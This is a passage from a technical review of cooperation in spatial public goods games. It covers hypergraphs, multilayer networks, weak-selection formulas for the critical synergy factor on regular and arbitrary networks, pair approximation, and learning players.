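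In this test, players could copy any of their co-players, so more overlap also left them with fewer people to copy. This could explain part of the difference between the arrangements.

Perc and colleagues' review describes overlap as the key factor behind cooperation on two-type networks, and uses it to explain the earlier scale-free result, since hubs' groups overlap heavily. Peña and Rochat's own simulations give this explanation little support. They took the groups of a scale-free network and reassigned the players at random, keeping the size of every group and the number of groups each player belonged to. This removed much of the overlap but left cooperation almost unchanged. (Players in this test could copy anyone in their groups, which had already removed most of the hubs' advantage. Overlap could still matter more under the original rule.)

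### Random hypergraphs

If random groups overlap so little, they might behave like a well-mixed population. Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, using hypergraphs of 1,000 players with groups of two, three, four or five. Cooperators paid a cost in each game, and each player's payoff was its average over all its games. To update its strategy, a player picked one of its groups and copied the highest earner there with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs.

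A random hypergraph of this size needs about seven groups per player to connect everyone. At this density, some network reciprocity remained, and cooperators survived at an r/G below 1. As the researchers added more groups, the threshold rose towards 1, and dense hypergraphs recovered this well-mixed value. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues think sparse hypergraphs contain nearly isolated regions where cooperators can survive.

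The threshold stayed the same when players compared themselves with a random member of the group instead of copying the best player. The population only took longer to settle.

In hypergraphs with a moderately uneven number of groups per player, the threshold was the same as in even ones, but in scale-free hypergraphs it moved towards 1, removing the remaining advantage. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to hubs, which join regions that would otherwise be almost separate. Their use of average payoffs probably contributes too, because it removes the hubs' main advantage, so the result does not contradict the scale-free simulations in which players add up their payoffs.

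### Group size in hypergraphs

In the sparsest random hypergraphs, larger groups had a lower threshold in terms of r/G. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to density, the share of all possible groups that are present. With seven groups per player, a hypergraph of pairs contains about 0.7 per cent of all possible pairs, whereas a hypergraph of groups of five contains less than a billionth of all possible groups of five, so by this measure it is much further from a well-mixed population. But a player in seven groups of five also has about 28 co-players instead of seven, which should make the population closer to well-mixed, so density in this sense can't be the whole explanation.

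Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion for uneven hypergraphs in *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*. They analyse when a strategy can survive and expect reciprocity between players to increase with group size.

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found the opposite on artificial collaboration networks with hubs, where groups had three, five or seven members. With a cost per game, larger groups cooperated less even at the same r/G. With the split cost and pairwise comparison, group size made no difference, and cooperation began at an r/G of about 0.2 for all three sizes. They conclude that groups of about three are generally best. So dividing r by G does not give a general rule for the effect of group size, even when groups are defined separately from links.

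Groups of different sizes may also differ in how productive they are. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues let the synergy factor in a group of G players be αG^β, where α sets the general level of returns and β sets how fast they grow with group size. If a fraction p_G of a player's groups have size G, then in a well-mixed population cooperators earn more on average when

α > 1 / (sum over all group sizes of p_G × G^(β − 1))

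Suppose that half of each player's groups are pairs and half are groups of five. If β = 0, every group has the same synergy factor, which must exceed 2.86. If β = 2, α must exceed 0.286. At that threshold, the synergy factor is 1.14 in pairs and 7.14 in groups of five, so a contributor gets back 57 per cent of each unit in a pair and 143 per cent in a group of five. Cooperators then break even only because the larger groups present no dilemma. In simulations of 35 mixtures of group sizes, the threshold was close to the formula's value, though slightly lower in sparse hypergraphs.

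The same study used 577,886 papers in American Physical Society journals to estimate how returns depend on team size. The estimated best size was three authors for *Physical Review Letters* and five for *Physical Review Applied*. These estimates assume that scientists already take part in teams of each size in proportion to r/G, so the "best" size is the one that accounts for the most authorships.

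Hypergraphs can also be highly ordered rather than random, like the triangular lattice in Villegas and Meloni's 2026 simulations, where neighbours always share two groups. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) studies games in which an extra contribution does not always add the same amount. Peña and Rochat expected differences in group size to matter more in such games than in the linear one.

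### Games on several layers

People can also belong to several networks at once, for example at work and among friends. A multilayer network represents each kind of relation as a separate layer with its own links. In one type, the multiplex network, the same players appear on every layer. Battiston, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks*, report that such layers can boost cooperation. They also name correlations between the layers' structures as one of three main sources of behaviour that the layers would not show on their own.

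It matters whether the same links recur. Suppose everyone plays on two square lattices with the same r, uses one strategy on both, adds up the payoffs, and copies neighbours on the first lattice. If both lattices have the same links, the second only doubles every payoff difference, so a cooperator at a straight border still earns more than the defector facing it when r is above 25/11, or about 2.27.

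Now suppose that the second lattice places the players at random. The cooperator and the defector then meet equally many cooperators there on average, and the cooperator gets back only r from the 5 units it contributes. Its total lead over the defector is

(11r/5 − 5) + (r − 5)

which is positive only if r is above 3.125. The second layer now makes cooperation harder, because clusters on the first lattice are scattered across it.

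A second layer with the same links as the first has no effect if r is the same on both, but it can help cooperators if r differs. If players average their payoffs from two identical lattices with r = 4.5 and r = 3.5, the result is the same as on a single lattice with r = 4. Cooperators then survive on both lattices, although they would die out on the second alone, because its r is below the 3.74 they need at a typical noise level.

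Players may also use different strategies on different layers. Perc and colleagues describe two coupled lattices on which a player's success is a weighted average of its payoffs from both. When one lattice has almost all the weight, cooperation does much better on the other. Part of the reason must be that defecting there brings so little advantage. If that lattice's payoffs have a weight of 10 per cent, a defector who saves 5 units improves its measured success by only 0.5. The heavily weighted lattice behaves almost as if it were alone, and cooperators there remain more vulnerable to defectors.

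## Mathematical results when everyone has the same number of neighbours

Mathematicians have derived formulas for the critical synergy factor r*, above which a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors more often than it would by chance. This quantity is related to the survival threshold of 3.74, for which nobody has a formula. The formulas for r* hold under weak selection, when payoffs have very little influence on whom players copy. On a large network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, r* then depends only on the update rule, the group size G and the clustering coefficient C.

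### Why the theory assumes weak selection

A population of 100 players has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible arrangements of cooperators and defectors. An exact calculation must generally track how the population moves among all of them. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) note in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of players, so for ordinary selection strengths an exact calculation is feasible only on special networks such as stars.

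If payoffs have no influence, a single cooperator takes over a population of N players with probability 1/N. If payoffs have a small influence, this probability shifts roughly in proportion to the strength of selection. Whether it rises or falls depends on how much cooperators earn compared with the players they compete with, averaged over the arrangements that arise when players copy each other regardless of payoff. Because the public goods game is linear, calculating this average requires only the probability that two given players have the same strategy. A nonlinear game can require joint probabilities for three or more players.

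Wang and Su also justify weak selection on non-mathematical grounds, arguing that many factors other than the game affect how well an individual does. But selection is much stronger in the usual simulations. Wang and Szolnoki checked their formulas on the square lattice using simulations with noise equivalent to K = 500 in the standard set-up, where K is usually 0.5. At r = 5, a cooperator on a straight border earns 6 more than the defector facing it. The defector copies the cooperator more than 99.99 per cent of the time at K = 0.5, but only 50.3 per cent of the time at K = 500.

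### Tracing strategies back to a common ancestor

Suppose players copy random neighbours regardless of payoffs. Each player then got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Traced back in time, this line of descent is a random walk on the network. The lines of any two players eventually meet at a common ancestor, and the players have the same strategy unless a mutation has occurred since that ancestor. If mutations are very rare, the probability that the players differ is proportional to the time since their common ancestor.

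Geneticists call this kind of resemblance identity by descent. Wang and Szolnoki apply it to public goods games, using a method from *Games on graphs*, a 2014 survey by Allen and Nowak. Their derivation covers networks that look the same from every player's position, including all the usual lattices whose opposite edges are joined.

Suppose a random walk of n steps leads from one player to another, and let τ(n) be the average number of steps, counting both lines, before the two players' lines meet. When either line takes a step back in time, the pair becomes, on average, like a pair separated by a walk of n + 1 steps. This would give τ(n) = 1 + τ(n + 1), except that the walk sometimes ends where it began, in which case the two players are the same and their meeting time is zero.

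Let p(n) be the probability of such a return. A random walk on a regular network visits all N places equally often in the long run, so it takes N steps on average to come back to its start. Each return therefore reduces the meeting time from N to zero, and the corrected equation is

τ(n) = 1 + τ(n + 1) − N · p(n)

or

τ(n + 1) − τ(n) = N · p(n) − 1

The left-hand side measures how much less a player resembles those n + 1 steps away than those n steps away. In a large population, the 1 is negligible, and the loss of resemblance is proportional to p(n). Only four of these probabilities matter:

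- p(0) = 1, because a walk of no steps is still at its start.
- p(1) = 0, because no player is its own neighbour.
- p(2) = 1/k, because one of the k possible second steps leads back.
- p(3) = (k − 1)C/k², because the second step must reach another neighbour of the starting player, which has probability (k − 1)C/k, and the third must then lead back, which has probability 1/k.

The clustering coefficient enters only through p(3), since a walk can return in exactly three steps only by going around a triangle.

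### From resemblance to r*

The tallies used for cluster borders now give the payoffs. A player's income is r/G times the number of contributions made to its pots. In terms of random walks, this tally counts the player once, each of its k neighbours twice, and the player at the end of each of the k² possible two-step walks once. On the square lattice, the weights add up to 1 + 8 + 16 = 25. (Four of the 16 walks return to the player, which brings its own weight to the familiar 5.)

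Under pairwise comparison, a cooperator competes with a direct neighbour. To find its average lead, we compare each part of its tally with the same part of the neighbour's tally, which refers to players one step further from the cooperator:

- The player itself, with weight 1, contributes a lead of 1 × p(0) = 1.
- The neighbours, with total weight 2k, contribute 2k × p(1) = 0.
- The two-step walks, with total weight k², contribute k² × p(2) = k.

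The total is 1 + k, or G. This is the average lead of a cooperator over a neighbouring defector across all the arrangements that payoff-blind copying produces. The lead is worth r/G per unit, and the cooperator pays G units more than the defector, so cooperation has the advantage if

(r/G) × G > G, or r > G

Under death-birth updating, the dead player's neighbours compete for its place. A cooperator therefore competes with players two steps away, and the comparison spans two steps instead of one:

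- The player itself contributes p(0) + p(1) = 1.
- The neighbours contribute 2k × [p(1) + p(2)] = 2.
- The two-step walks contribute k² × [p(2) + p(3)] = k + (k − 1)C.

The total lead is k + 3 + (k − 1)C, or G + 2 + (G − 2)C. Setting its value equal to the extra cost gives

r* = G²/(G + 2 + (G − 2)C)

This agrees with the result that Wang and Szolnoki express in terms of p(3). Both give 25/7 (about 3.57) for the square lattice, 81/14 (about 5.79) for the square lattice with eight neighbours and 49/11 (about 4.45) for the triangular lattice. In *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) found that the contrast between competing with first and second neighbours also holds for games with any number of strategies.

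The term 2 + (G − 2)C has a simple meaning. Two linked players share the group that each of them hosts, plus one group for every neighbour they have in common, and they have (G − 2)C common neighbours on average. If S is the number of groups that linked players share on average, then

r* = G²/(G + S)

Sharing more groups lowers r* because cooperators tend to be linked to one another, so they collect each other's contributions more often. Their competitors, two steps away, gain less.

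| Network | G | C | Shared groups, S | r*, death-birth | r*, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, two neighbours each | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 3 |
| Honeycomb lattice | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Square lattice | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Kagome lattice | 5 | 1/3 | 3 | 3.13 | 5 |
| Triangular lattice | 7 | 2/5 | 4 | 4.45 | 7 |
| Square lattice, eight neighbours | 9 | 3/7 | 5 | 5.79 | 9 |

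(Wang and Szolnoki use different names for two of the lattices. They call the one with three neighbours per player triangular and the one with six hexagonal.)

The kagome lattice has a lower r* than the square lattice, although it had fewer cooperators in the simulations by Flores and colleagues at r = 4 with almost no noise. Those simulations used a different update rule and much stronger selection, so a ranking of networks from one setting does not carry over to the other.

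### Small populations and tests by simulation

In a finite population, the 1 in the equation for meeting times is no longer negligible. Under pairwise comparison, the three losses of resemblance become N − 1, −1 and N/k − 1. With the same weights as before, they add up to

(N − 1) − 2k + k²(N/k − 1) = G(N − G)

Dividing by N − 1, which measures how often neighbours differ, gives a lead of G(N − G)/(N − 1). The condition for cooperation is therefore

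r > G(N − 1)/(N − G)

This is exactly the threshold for groups drawn at random from a finite well-mixed population. It depends only on the group size and the population size, not on the network's shape.

The corresponding formula for death-birth updating is

r* = G²(N − 2)/(N(G + S) − 2G²)

On a square lattice of 400 players, r* is 3.62, close to the value for a large population. On a lattice of 25, it is 4.6, or 6 under pairwise comparison. If each of the 25 players has eight neighbours, r* is 9.9, above the group size of nine. Each group then contains more than a third of the population, so it is hard for cooperators to keep their contributions among themselves.

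Wang and Szolnoki tested the formulas with two million runs on lattices of 25 players and 10,000 runs on lattices of 400. They started with about half the players cooperating, so selection favours cooperation if the final share of cooperators averages more than one half. The average crossed one half at the predicted synergy factors.

### When players can also keep their own strategy

Death-birth updating ignores the old strategy of the player being replaced. Under a third rule, usually called imitation updating, a player either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with a higher chance of choosing the strategies of more successful players. When everyone has k neighbours, a cooperator then competes partly with its direct neighbours, with weight 2/(k + 2), and partly with players two steps away, with weight k/(k + 2).

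On the square lattice, the two leads are 5 and 7, with weights of one third and two thirds. Their weighted average is 19/3, so r* is 75/19, or about 3.95. For the triangular lattice, r* is 4.9, and for the lattice with eight neighbours, it is 6.23. All three values of r* lie between those for death-birth updating and pairwise comparison.

Wang and Szolnoki also gave players inertia by multiplying the weight of their own strategy by e^τ, where τ measures inertia, not a meeting time. On a square lattice of 400 players, r* rises from 3.68 at τ = −2 to 4.00 at τ = 0, 4.66 at τ = 2 and 4.98 at τ = 4. In a large population, r* approaches G as inertia becomes very strong. As τ becomes very negative, a player's own strategy loses its weight and the rule becomes death-birth updating.

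They attribute the harm to slower cluster growth. In their simulations, 100 steps with high inertia left only small islands of each strategy, which gave defectors many cooperators to exploit, while low inertia produced larger patches. But slower copying cannot be the whole reason, because inertia also slows copying under pairwise comparison, where they show it has no effect on r*. The formulas suggest that the harm comes from a change in whom players compete with. Under imitation updating, inertia shifts competition from players two steps away to direct neighbours, whereas under pairwise comparison all competition is already between direct neighbours.

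### Why low noise restores the network's advantage

The result for pairwise comparison and the simulations are both correct, although cooperators on the square lattice survive from r = 3.74 in the simulations under the same rule. The results differ because the strength of selection affects the clusters.

A cooperator on the square lattice adds 5 to its own tally and 2 to that of a neighbouring defector, for a lead of 3. Without clusters, it would need r above 25/3 to out-earn the defector. Payoff-blind copying creates clusters, and the other cooperators in them add an average of 2 to the lead. The total lead of 5 lowers the threshold to exactly 5. The benefit of having cooperators nearby therefore exactly offsets the disadvantage of sharing pots with a competitor. By the calculation above, the two cancel on any lattice, however many triangles it has.

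Chance alone produces ragged clusters with many steps, bumps and isolated players. At low noise, payoffs also shape the clusters. Cooperators who jut out among defectors lose quickly, while those on straight borders, with a lead of 11, hold their places. The remaining cooperators are therefore in better positions than chance alone would have given them, and their average lead can differ from 5. This account fits the border calculations, but nobody has derived a formula for the survival threshold from it.

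The account also fits Szolnoki and colleagues' finding that the survival threshold rose steadily as noise increased, and Takiguchi and Nemoto's limit of r = G for large networks without loops at high noise.

The death-birth value of 25/7 is close to the survival threshold for pairwise comparison at low noise, but this is largely a coincidence. Both values come from dividing 25 by a cooperator's lead. In the death-birth formula, that lead is 7, an average over arrangements formed by chance, whereas at low noise the threshold depends on who wins at particular places along a border.

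Death-birth updating also behaves differently when selection is stronger. Wang, Li and Szolnoki illustrate this with a two-player game on a lattice of 100 by 100 players. At a selection strength of 0.01, one strategy soon took over, much as it would by chance, but at 0.1 cooperators and defectors settled into a lasting mixture. The r* from the theory therefore does not predict where such a mixture begins or ends.

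### The rule for pairs

The formulas for groups grew out of a simpler result for games between two players. In the donation game, a cooperator pays c to give a neighbour b, and a defector pays and gives nothing. Ohtsuki, Hauert, Lieberman and Nowak found in 2006 that, under death-birth updating and weak selection, a large network with k neighbours per player favours cooperation if

b/c > k

The random-walk method gives the same rule. A player's payoff per neighbour is b times the neighbour's cooperation minus c times its own. Over two steps, the lead in benefits is b × [p(1) + p(2)] = b/k and the extra cost is c × [p(0) + p(1)] = c, so cooperation is favoured when b/k > c. Over one step, as in pairwise comparison, the lead in benefits is b × p(1) = 0, so cooperation has no advantage in a large population, however large b is.

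Triangles do not affect the rule for pairs, because p(3) does not appear in it. They matter in the group game because players two steps apart both share pots and compete for places, so the comparison extends to walks of three steps.

The 2006 derivation was not rigorous. Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, proved the rule for any regular network that is large enough, whatever its shape and however many cooperators there are at the start, provided that their places are random. For imitation updating, the same proof gives b/c > k + 2. In a population of N players under death-birth updating, Chen's condition becomes

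b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k)

if k is less than N/2. For k = 4, the right-hand side is 4.26 in a population of 100. When all players are neighbours, cooperation is always at a disadvantage in populations of three or more. Chen's approximation leaves an error whose size can depend on the network, so the strength of selection that counts as weak may differ from one network to another.

Group games and pairwise games can be compared using the net cost of a contribution, which is its cost minus the share the contributor gets back. *Evolutionary dynamics of general group interactions in structured populations* (Li, Broom and colleagues, 2016) shows that, on networks without triangles, selection favours cooperation in groups of size G when the total benefit to others exceeds G(G − 1)/2 times this net cost. The factor is 10 for groups of five and 4 for pairs on the same network. A contribution in the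 group game also benefits players two steps away, who compete with the contributor under death-birth updating.

Cooperation needs a higher r/G in pairs than in groups of five, though. If each pair of neighbours on the square lattice plays its own public goods game, b is r/2 and c is 1 − r/2, so b/c > 4 means r > 1.6, or r/G > 0.8. With groups of five, the threshold is 0.71. A contribution to a group of five benefits four other players instead of one, so the same r/G produces four times as much benefit for others.

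### Pair approximation and the missing triangles

The older method behind these results is pair approximation. It follows two quantities, the fraction x of cooperators in the population and the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. Under weak selection, the second quantity changes much faster than the first, and it soon settles at

(k − 2)x/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1)

Each neighbour of a defector cooperates with probability only (k − 2)x/(k − 1). With four neighbours and half the population cooperating, on average two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with one third of a defector's. Once this local pattern has formed, a single equation describes how x slowly changes.

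Applying this method to the public goods game with death-birth updating, Li, Wu and Wang (2013), in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each alone*, obtained

r > G²/(G + 2)

The pair-approximation formula is the random-walk formula with C = 0, because pair approximation assumes that a player's neighbours are not linked to one another. Leaving out these triangles does not affect the result on the square lattice, which has none. On the triangular lattice, however, pair approximation gives a threshold of 5.44 instead of 4.45, and on the lattice with eight neighbours it gives 7.36 instead of 5.79.

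Li, Wu and Wang tested their formula on random regular networks of 400 players, with a million runs for each setting, and the results agreed well with it. On the ring, where each player has two neighbours, the formula gives r > 9/5, which matches an earlier exact result. They also found that when r is above the threshold, a single defector is less likely to take over a population of cooperators than it would be by chance. The same threshold therefore separates the conditions that favour cooperators from those that favour defectors, whichever type starts out rare.

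For the linear game, the 2016 paper by Li, Broom and colleagues turns this into an equation for the whole population:

rate of change of x ∝ x(1 − x) · [r(G + 2)/G − G]

The equation has the same form as the replicator equation for a well-mixed population. Below the threshold, the population moves to full defection from any starting mixture, and above it to full cooperation. There is no range of r in which the two types coexist, unlike on the square lattice at K = 0.5.

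In nonlinear games, networks can hinder cooperation. Li, Broom and colleagues study a game in which the pot pays out only if every member contributes. In a mixed population, cooperators can always take over if they are common enough at the start. On a regular network under death-birth updating, they die out from any starting mixture if b/c is below (G − 1)/(G − 2), which is 1.25 for groups of six. Here b is the value that each contribution adds to the pot when it pays out. Networks do help when b/c is extremely high (above 1,280 for groups of six), because even rare cooperators can then spread.

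Li, Wu and Wang also studied games in which each additional contributor adds slightly more to the pot than the last. In these games, cooperation can be hardest with a moderate number of neighbours, whereas in the linear game every extra neighbour makes it harder. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016) studied games with more than two players in general in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*. They found that pair approximation agreed with simulations on random regular networks but differed systematically from them on other networks.

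### Why r*/G can rise with group size

On networks without triangles, the death-birth formula gives r*/G = G/(G + 2). This ratio rises from 0.6 for groups of three to 0.71 for groups of five and 0.93 for groups of 25, so the network's advantage nearly disappears in large groups. Szolnoki and Perc, however, simulated large groups on the square lattice and found that the survival threshold divided by G fell as groups grew.

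One reason is that groups grow in different ways in the two cases. On a triangle-free network, groups grow only when players have more neighbours, and a player can copy any of its neighbours. Two linked players still share only two groups, however many each belongs to. Szolnoki and Perc instead enlarged the patch of the lattice that each player plays with, so that nearby players shared most of their groups. In one version, players still copied only their four nearest neighbours.

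The random-walk method can separate these changes. On a lattice, the formula G²/(G + S) also holds if players copy over a different range from the one they play over, as long as S counts the groups that a player shares with those it can copy. With square patches, the death-birth values of r*/G in a very large population are:

| Group size | No triangles, copying all neighbours | Square patches, copying anyone in the patch | Square patches, copying the four nearest players |
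|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 289 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

When the range of copying stays fixed, r*/G falls as groups grow, as it did in the simulations. When the range grows with the patch, r*/G hardly changes, because the overlap between groups grows in proportion to their size. Networks without triangles have no such overlap, and r*/G rises.

The range of copying is only part of the explanation, however. When players could copy anyone in the group they host, the simulated threshold still fell to about 0.25 for groups of 301, whereas the middle column stays at 0.64. Under weak selection, r*/G cannot fall below one half even with the most favourable copying range, because two players cannot share more than all G of their groups.

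Szolnoki and Perc also used pairwise comparison, for which the weak-selection threshold is r = G for every group size and copying range. The low thresholds in their simulations must therefore depend on strong selection, which lets cooperators exploit their large payoff lead across straight borders. This lead grows with the size of the patch.

### Players who learn from their own payoffs

Under all these update rules, players copy others. Suppose instead that each player tries both strategies and keeps the one that gives it the higher payoff. Switching from defecting to contributing changes a player's total payoff across its groups by r − G, whatever its neighbours do. The player will therefore defect whenever r is below G, on any regular network, even inside a cluster of contributors.

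Imitation leads to a different result because a neighbour's payoff depends on its location as well as its strategy, and an imitator copies only the strategy. On a straight border at r = 3, a defector who copies the higher-payoff cooperator facing it lowers its own payoff from 4.2 to 2.2. The cooperator's payoff was higher because of the cooperators behind it, which the defector does not gain by switching. Network reciprocity in this game depends on players making such switches.

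Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed players who learn by reinforcement. Each player estimates how much each action will earn, usually chooses the one with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the estimates from its own results. Players also take future payoffs into account, and the discount factor, γ, is the weight they give the next round relative to the present one. For an ordinary public goods game with r between 1 and G, Geng and colleagues found that defection is the only stable outcome in which everyone is making their best choice.

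Cooperation can be stable below r = G if the players' actions change the game. In Geng and colleagues' model, a group has a synergy factor of r_A in good times and a lower one, r_B, in bad times. After each round in good times, the group enters bad times with a probability equal to its fraction of defectors. It returns to good times only after a round in which everyone contributes. Contributing in both states is stable if

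G < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1.

For example, suppose groups have five players, with r_A = 4, r_B = 2 and γ = 0.9. If everyone else contributes in good times, a player who defects once gains 0.2. But defecting also creates a one-in-five chance that the player's payoff in the next round will be 2 lower, an expected loss of 0.36 after discounting. Contributing is therefore better, even though r is below 5 in both states. If γ is 0.4, the expected loss is only 0.16, so defecting is better.

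We cannot test the unchanging game by setting r_A equal to r_B in this formula, because the proviso then fails, but we can repeat the comparison with a constant synergy factor r. Defecting then has no effect on later rounds and saves 1 − r/G in every round, so contributing is the better choice only if r is above G.

The network plays little part in this kind of cooperation, since the condition for it includes the group size but not the number of links. Geng and colleagues report that learners in sparser networks reached cooperation sooner, probably because each update used fewer results and so varied more at random, which helped them move away from defection.

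In the two-player donation game, Geng and colleagues found that learners can also remain mostly cooperative when defection would give a higher payoff, if they begin with high expectations and rarely try the other action. With b/c = 4, this can happen when players choose at random less than half the time. They cooperate because they estimate the payoff from defection poorly, and the effect disappears when they explore more.

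Players who remember earlier rounds can also sustain cooperation by responding to what others did. For the repeated donation game, Geng and colleagues found that repeating an action after a good result and changing it after a bad one is a stable strategy if γ > c/(b − c). This mechanism, direct reciprocity, works between two players without a network.

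## Mathematical results for networks of any shape

The formulas for r* in terms of group size and clustering hold only if everyone has the same number of neighbours. Uneven networks have no such short formula, but Wang and Su found a procedure that calculates r* from any network's list of links. They posted it in November 2024 as *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, and *Science Advances* published a revised version on 6 March 2026. The procedure still assumes weak selection.

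On an uneven network, the first cooperator's position affects its chance of taking over. If payoffs have no influence, then under pairwise comparison or death-birth updating a new strategy takes over with a probability proportional to the degree of the player who starts it. On a star with nine leaves, that probability is 1/2 for the hub and 1/18 for each leaf. The average over all ten players is still 1/10, so the definition of r* still applies if the first cooperator is placed at random.

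### From a list of links to r*

The calculation has three steps. The first finds how closely any two players resemble each other when payoffs have no influence. As on regular networks, the measure is the average number of steps before their lines of descent meet. For two different players i and j, this meeting time is

τ_ij = 1 + ½ × (average of τ_lj over i's neighbours l) + ½ × (average of τ_il over j's neighbours l)

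and τ_ii = 0. The 1 counts a step back in time by one of the two lines, which is equally likely to be either. There is one linear equation for each pair of players, so a network of 100 players has 4,950. Benjamin Allen and colleagues used the same equations in 2017 for games between pairs. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, also studied networks of any shape, with several kinds of social good, but their players interact only with direct neighbours.

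The second step brings in the groups. For each ordered pair of players, it calculates

Υ_ij = average over i's groups of [average over the group's members m of (τ_jm − τ_im)]

The difference τ_jm − τ_im is positive if m resembles i more than it resembles j. A high Υ_ij therefore means that i shares its pots mostly with players who are more likely to have i's strategy than j's. Player i is one of the members, so Υ_ij also includes what a cooperator gets back from its own contributions.

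The third step adds up these quantities over all ordered pairs of players, giving more weight to pairs that compete more often:

r* = (sum of w_ij × τ_ij) / (sum of w_ij × Υ_ij)

Under pairwise comparison, the weight w_ij is 1 if i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. Under death-birth updating, it is the sum of 1/k_l over all neighbours l that i and j have in common, because i and j compete only when such a neighbour dies, and each then has a 1/k_l chance of replacing it if payoffs don't matter. (Wang and Su write both weights as k_i times the probability that a random walk from i ends at j, after one step for pairwise comparison and two for death-birth updating.)

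The numerator represents cooperators' extra cost compared with their competitors, and the denominator represents their extra income per unit of r. If the denominator is zero or negative, no synergy factor is high enough. On the fully connected network, every group is the whole population and everyone has the same total meeting time with everyone else, so every Υ_ij is zero.

These formulas average a player's payoffs over its games. Adding the payoffs instead multiplies each term in both sums by G_i, the number of games player i takes part in. The equations remain manageable for fairly large networks. The largest that Wang and Su examined, a network of 643 political blogs, has 206,403 pairs.

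### The star under death-birth updating

On a star with n leaves, the calculation is short under death-birth updating. When a leaf dies, the hub always fills the vacancy because it is the leaf's only neighbour. When the hub dies, the leaves compete only with each other to replace it. The hub's payoff therefore never affects the outcome.

Take two leaves, L and M. Leaf L belongs to its own group, which consists of L and the hub, and to the hub's group, which contains everyone. In its own group, the hub resembles L and M equally, so it adds nothing to Υ. L itself adds τ_LM, which comes to τ_LM/2 when averaged over the two members. In the hub's group, the differences cancel because L and M have the same total meeting time with everyone. Averaging over the two groups gives Υ_LM = τ_LM/4, so

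r* = τ_LM / (τ_LM/4) = 4

whatever the number of leaves. The payoffs lead to the same answer. A cooperating leaf pays 2 units and gets back r/2 from the pot that a competing leaf does not share, so it earns more if r is above 4.

Wang and Su describe stars as particularly conducive to cooperation. On regular networks, r* rises with group size, reaching 5.79 on the square lattice with eight neighbours, whereas on a star it stays at 4 however large the hub's group becomes. But groups on the lattice have nine members, while all but one of the groups on a star have two. The mean group size on a star is always below 3, so r* is more than 1.33 times the mean group size, compared with 0.64 times on the lattice.

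A star even raises the r needed for cooperation above the level at which self-interest would produce it. A player gains by contributing to all its groups if r exceeds the harmonic mean of their sizes. With nine leaves, that mean is 3.33 for a leaf and 2.17 for the hub. When r is between 3.33 and 4, every player would do better to contribute, whatever the others did, but imitation still favours defectors.

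### Joined stars and added payoffs

Networks made of several stars are much better for cooperators. Wang and Su calculated r* for stars whose hubs are all linked to one another, and for "ceiling fans", in which the leaves of a single star are linked in pairs. With very many leaves per hub, the values are:

| Network | Mean group size | Pairwise, averaged | Pairwise, added | Death-birth, averaged | Death-birth, added |
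|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 3 | 4 | 1.50 | 4 | 4 |
| Two joined stars | 3 | 2.67 | 1.40 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Many joined stars | 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Ceiling fan | 4 | 5.25 | 2 | 3.38 | 2 |

Most of these values are below the mean group size. Several are also below 2, the size of the smallest groups on the stars, so cooperation is favoured even though contributing lowers the contributor's own payoff in every group.

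The value of 1.82 for two joined stars combines two kinds of competition. When a hub dies, its leaves compete with the other hub as well as with one another. In Wang and Su's sums, comparisons between a hub and the other hub's leaves add 8 parts to both the numerator and the denominator, which alone would give an r* of 1. Comparisons between leaves of the same hub add 12 parts to the numerator and 3 to the denominator, which alone would give the familiar 4. Together they give (8 + 12)/(8 + 3) = 20/11, or about 1.82.

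Hubs do so well in these comparisons because leaves copy their own hub, so often one star consists almost entirely of cooperators and the other almost entirely of defectors. The cooperating hub then earns about r − 1 per game, while a leaf of the defecting hub earns almost nothing. Adding up payoffs multiplies the hub's advantage by its number of games, so these comparisons outweigh comparisons between leaves. As the number of leaves per hub grows, r* therefore falls slowly toward 1, from 1.59 with eight leaves to 1.07 with 100.

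On a single star, adding up payoffs lowers r* from 4 to 1.5 under pairwise comparison, where the hub competes with its leaves. Adding them up makes no difference under death-birth updating because every leaf plays two games.

### All networks of three to eight players

Wang and Su also calculated r* for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players, about 92 per cent of which have eight. For comparison, they calculated the critical b/c in the donation game between pairs. They included a third update rule, birth-death updating, in which successful players are more likely to be chosen to reproduce and their copy replaces a random neighbour.

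| Share of networks, with averaged payoffs | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game: r* between 0 and 30 | 98.64% | 99.12% | 99.06% |
| Public goods game: r* above 30 | 1.31% | 0.83% | 0.89% |
| Public goods game: never favours cooperation | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Donation game: critical b/c between 0 and 30 | 0% | 31.65% | 0% |
| Donation game: never favours cooperation | 100% | 51.52% | 100% |

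The 0.05 per cent consists of six networks, the fully connected one of each size. The best networks for cooperation have few links and range from chains under birth-death updating to star-like shapes under death-birth updating.

From these results, Wang and Su conclude that public goods games can support cooperation on almost all networks. This is true if "support" means that some synergy factor is high enough. But no group in the survey has more than eight members, so when r is above 8, every contribution returns more to the contributor than they put in, and there is no dilemma. An r* of 30 is far above that limit.

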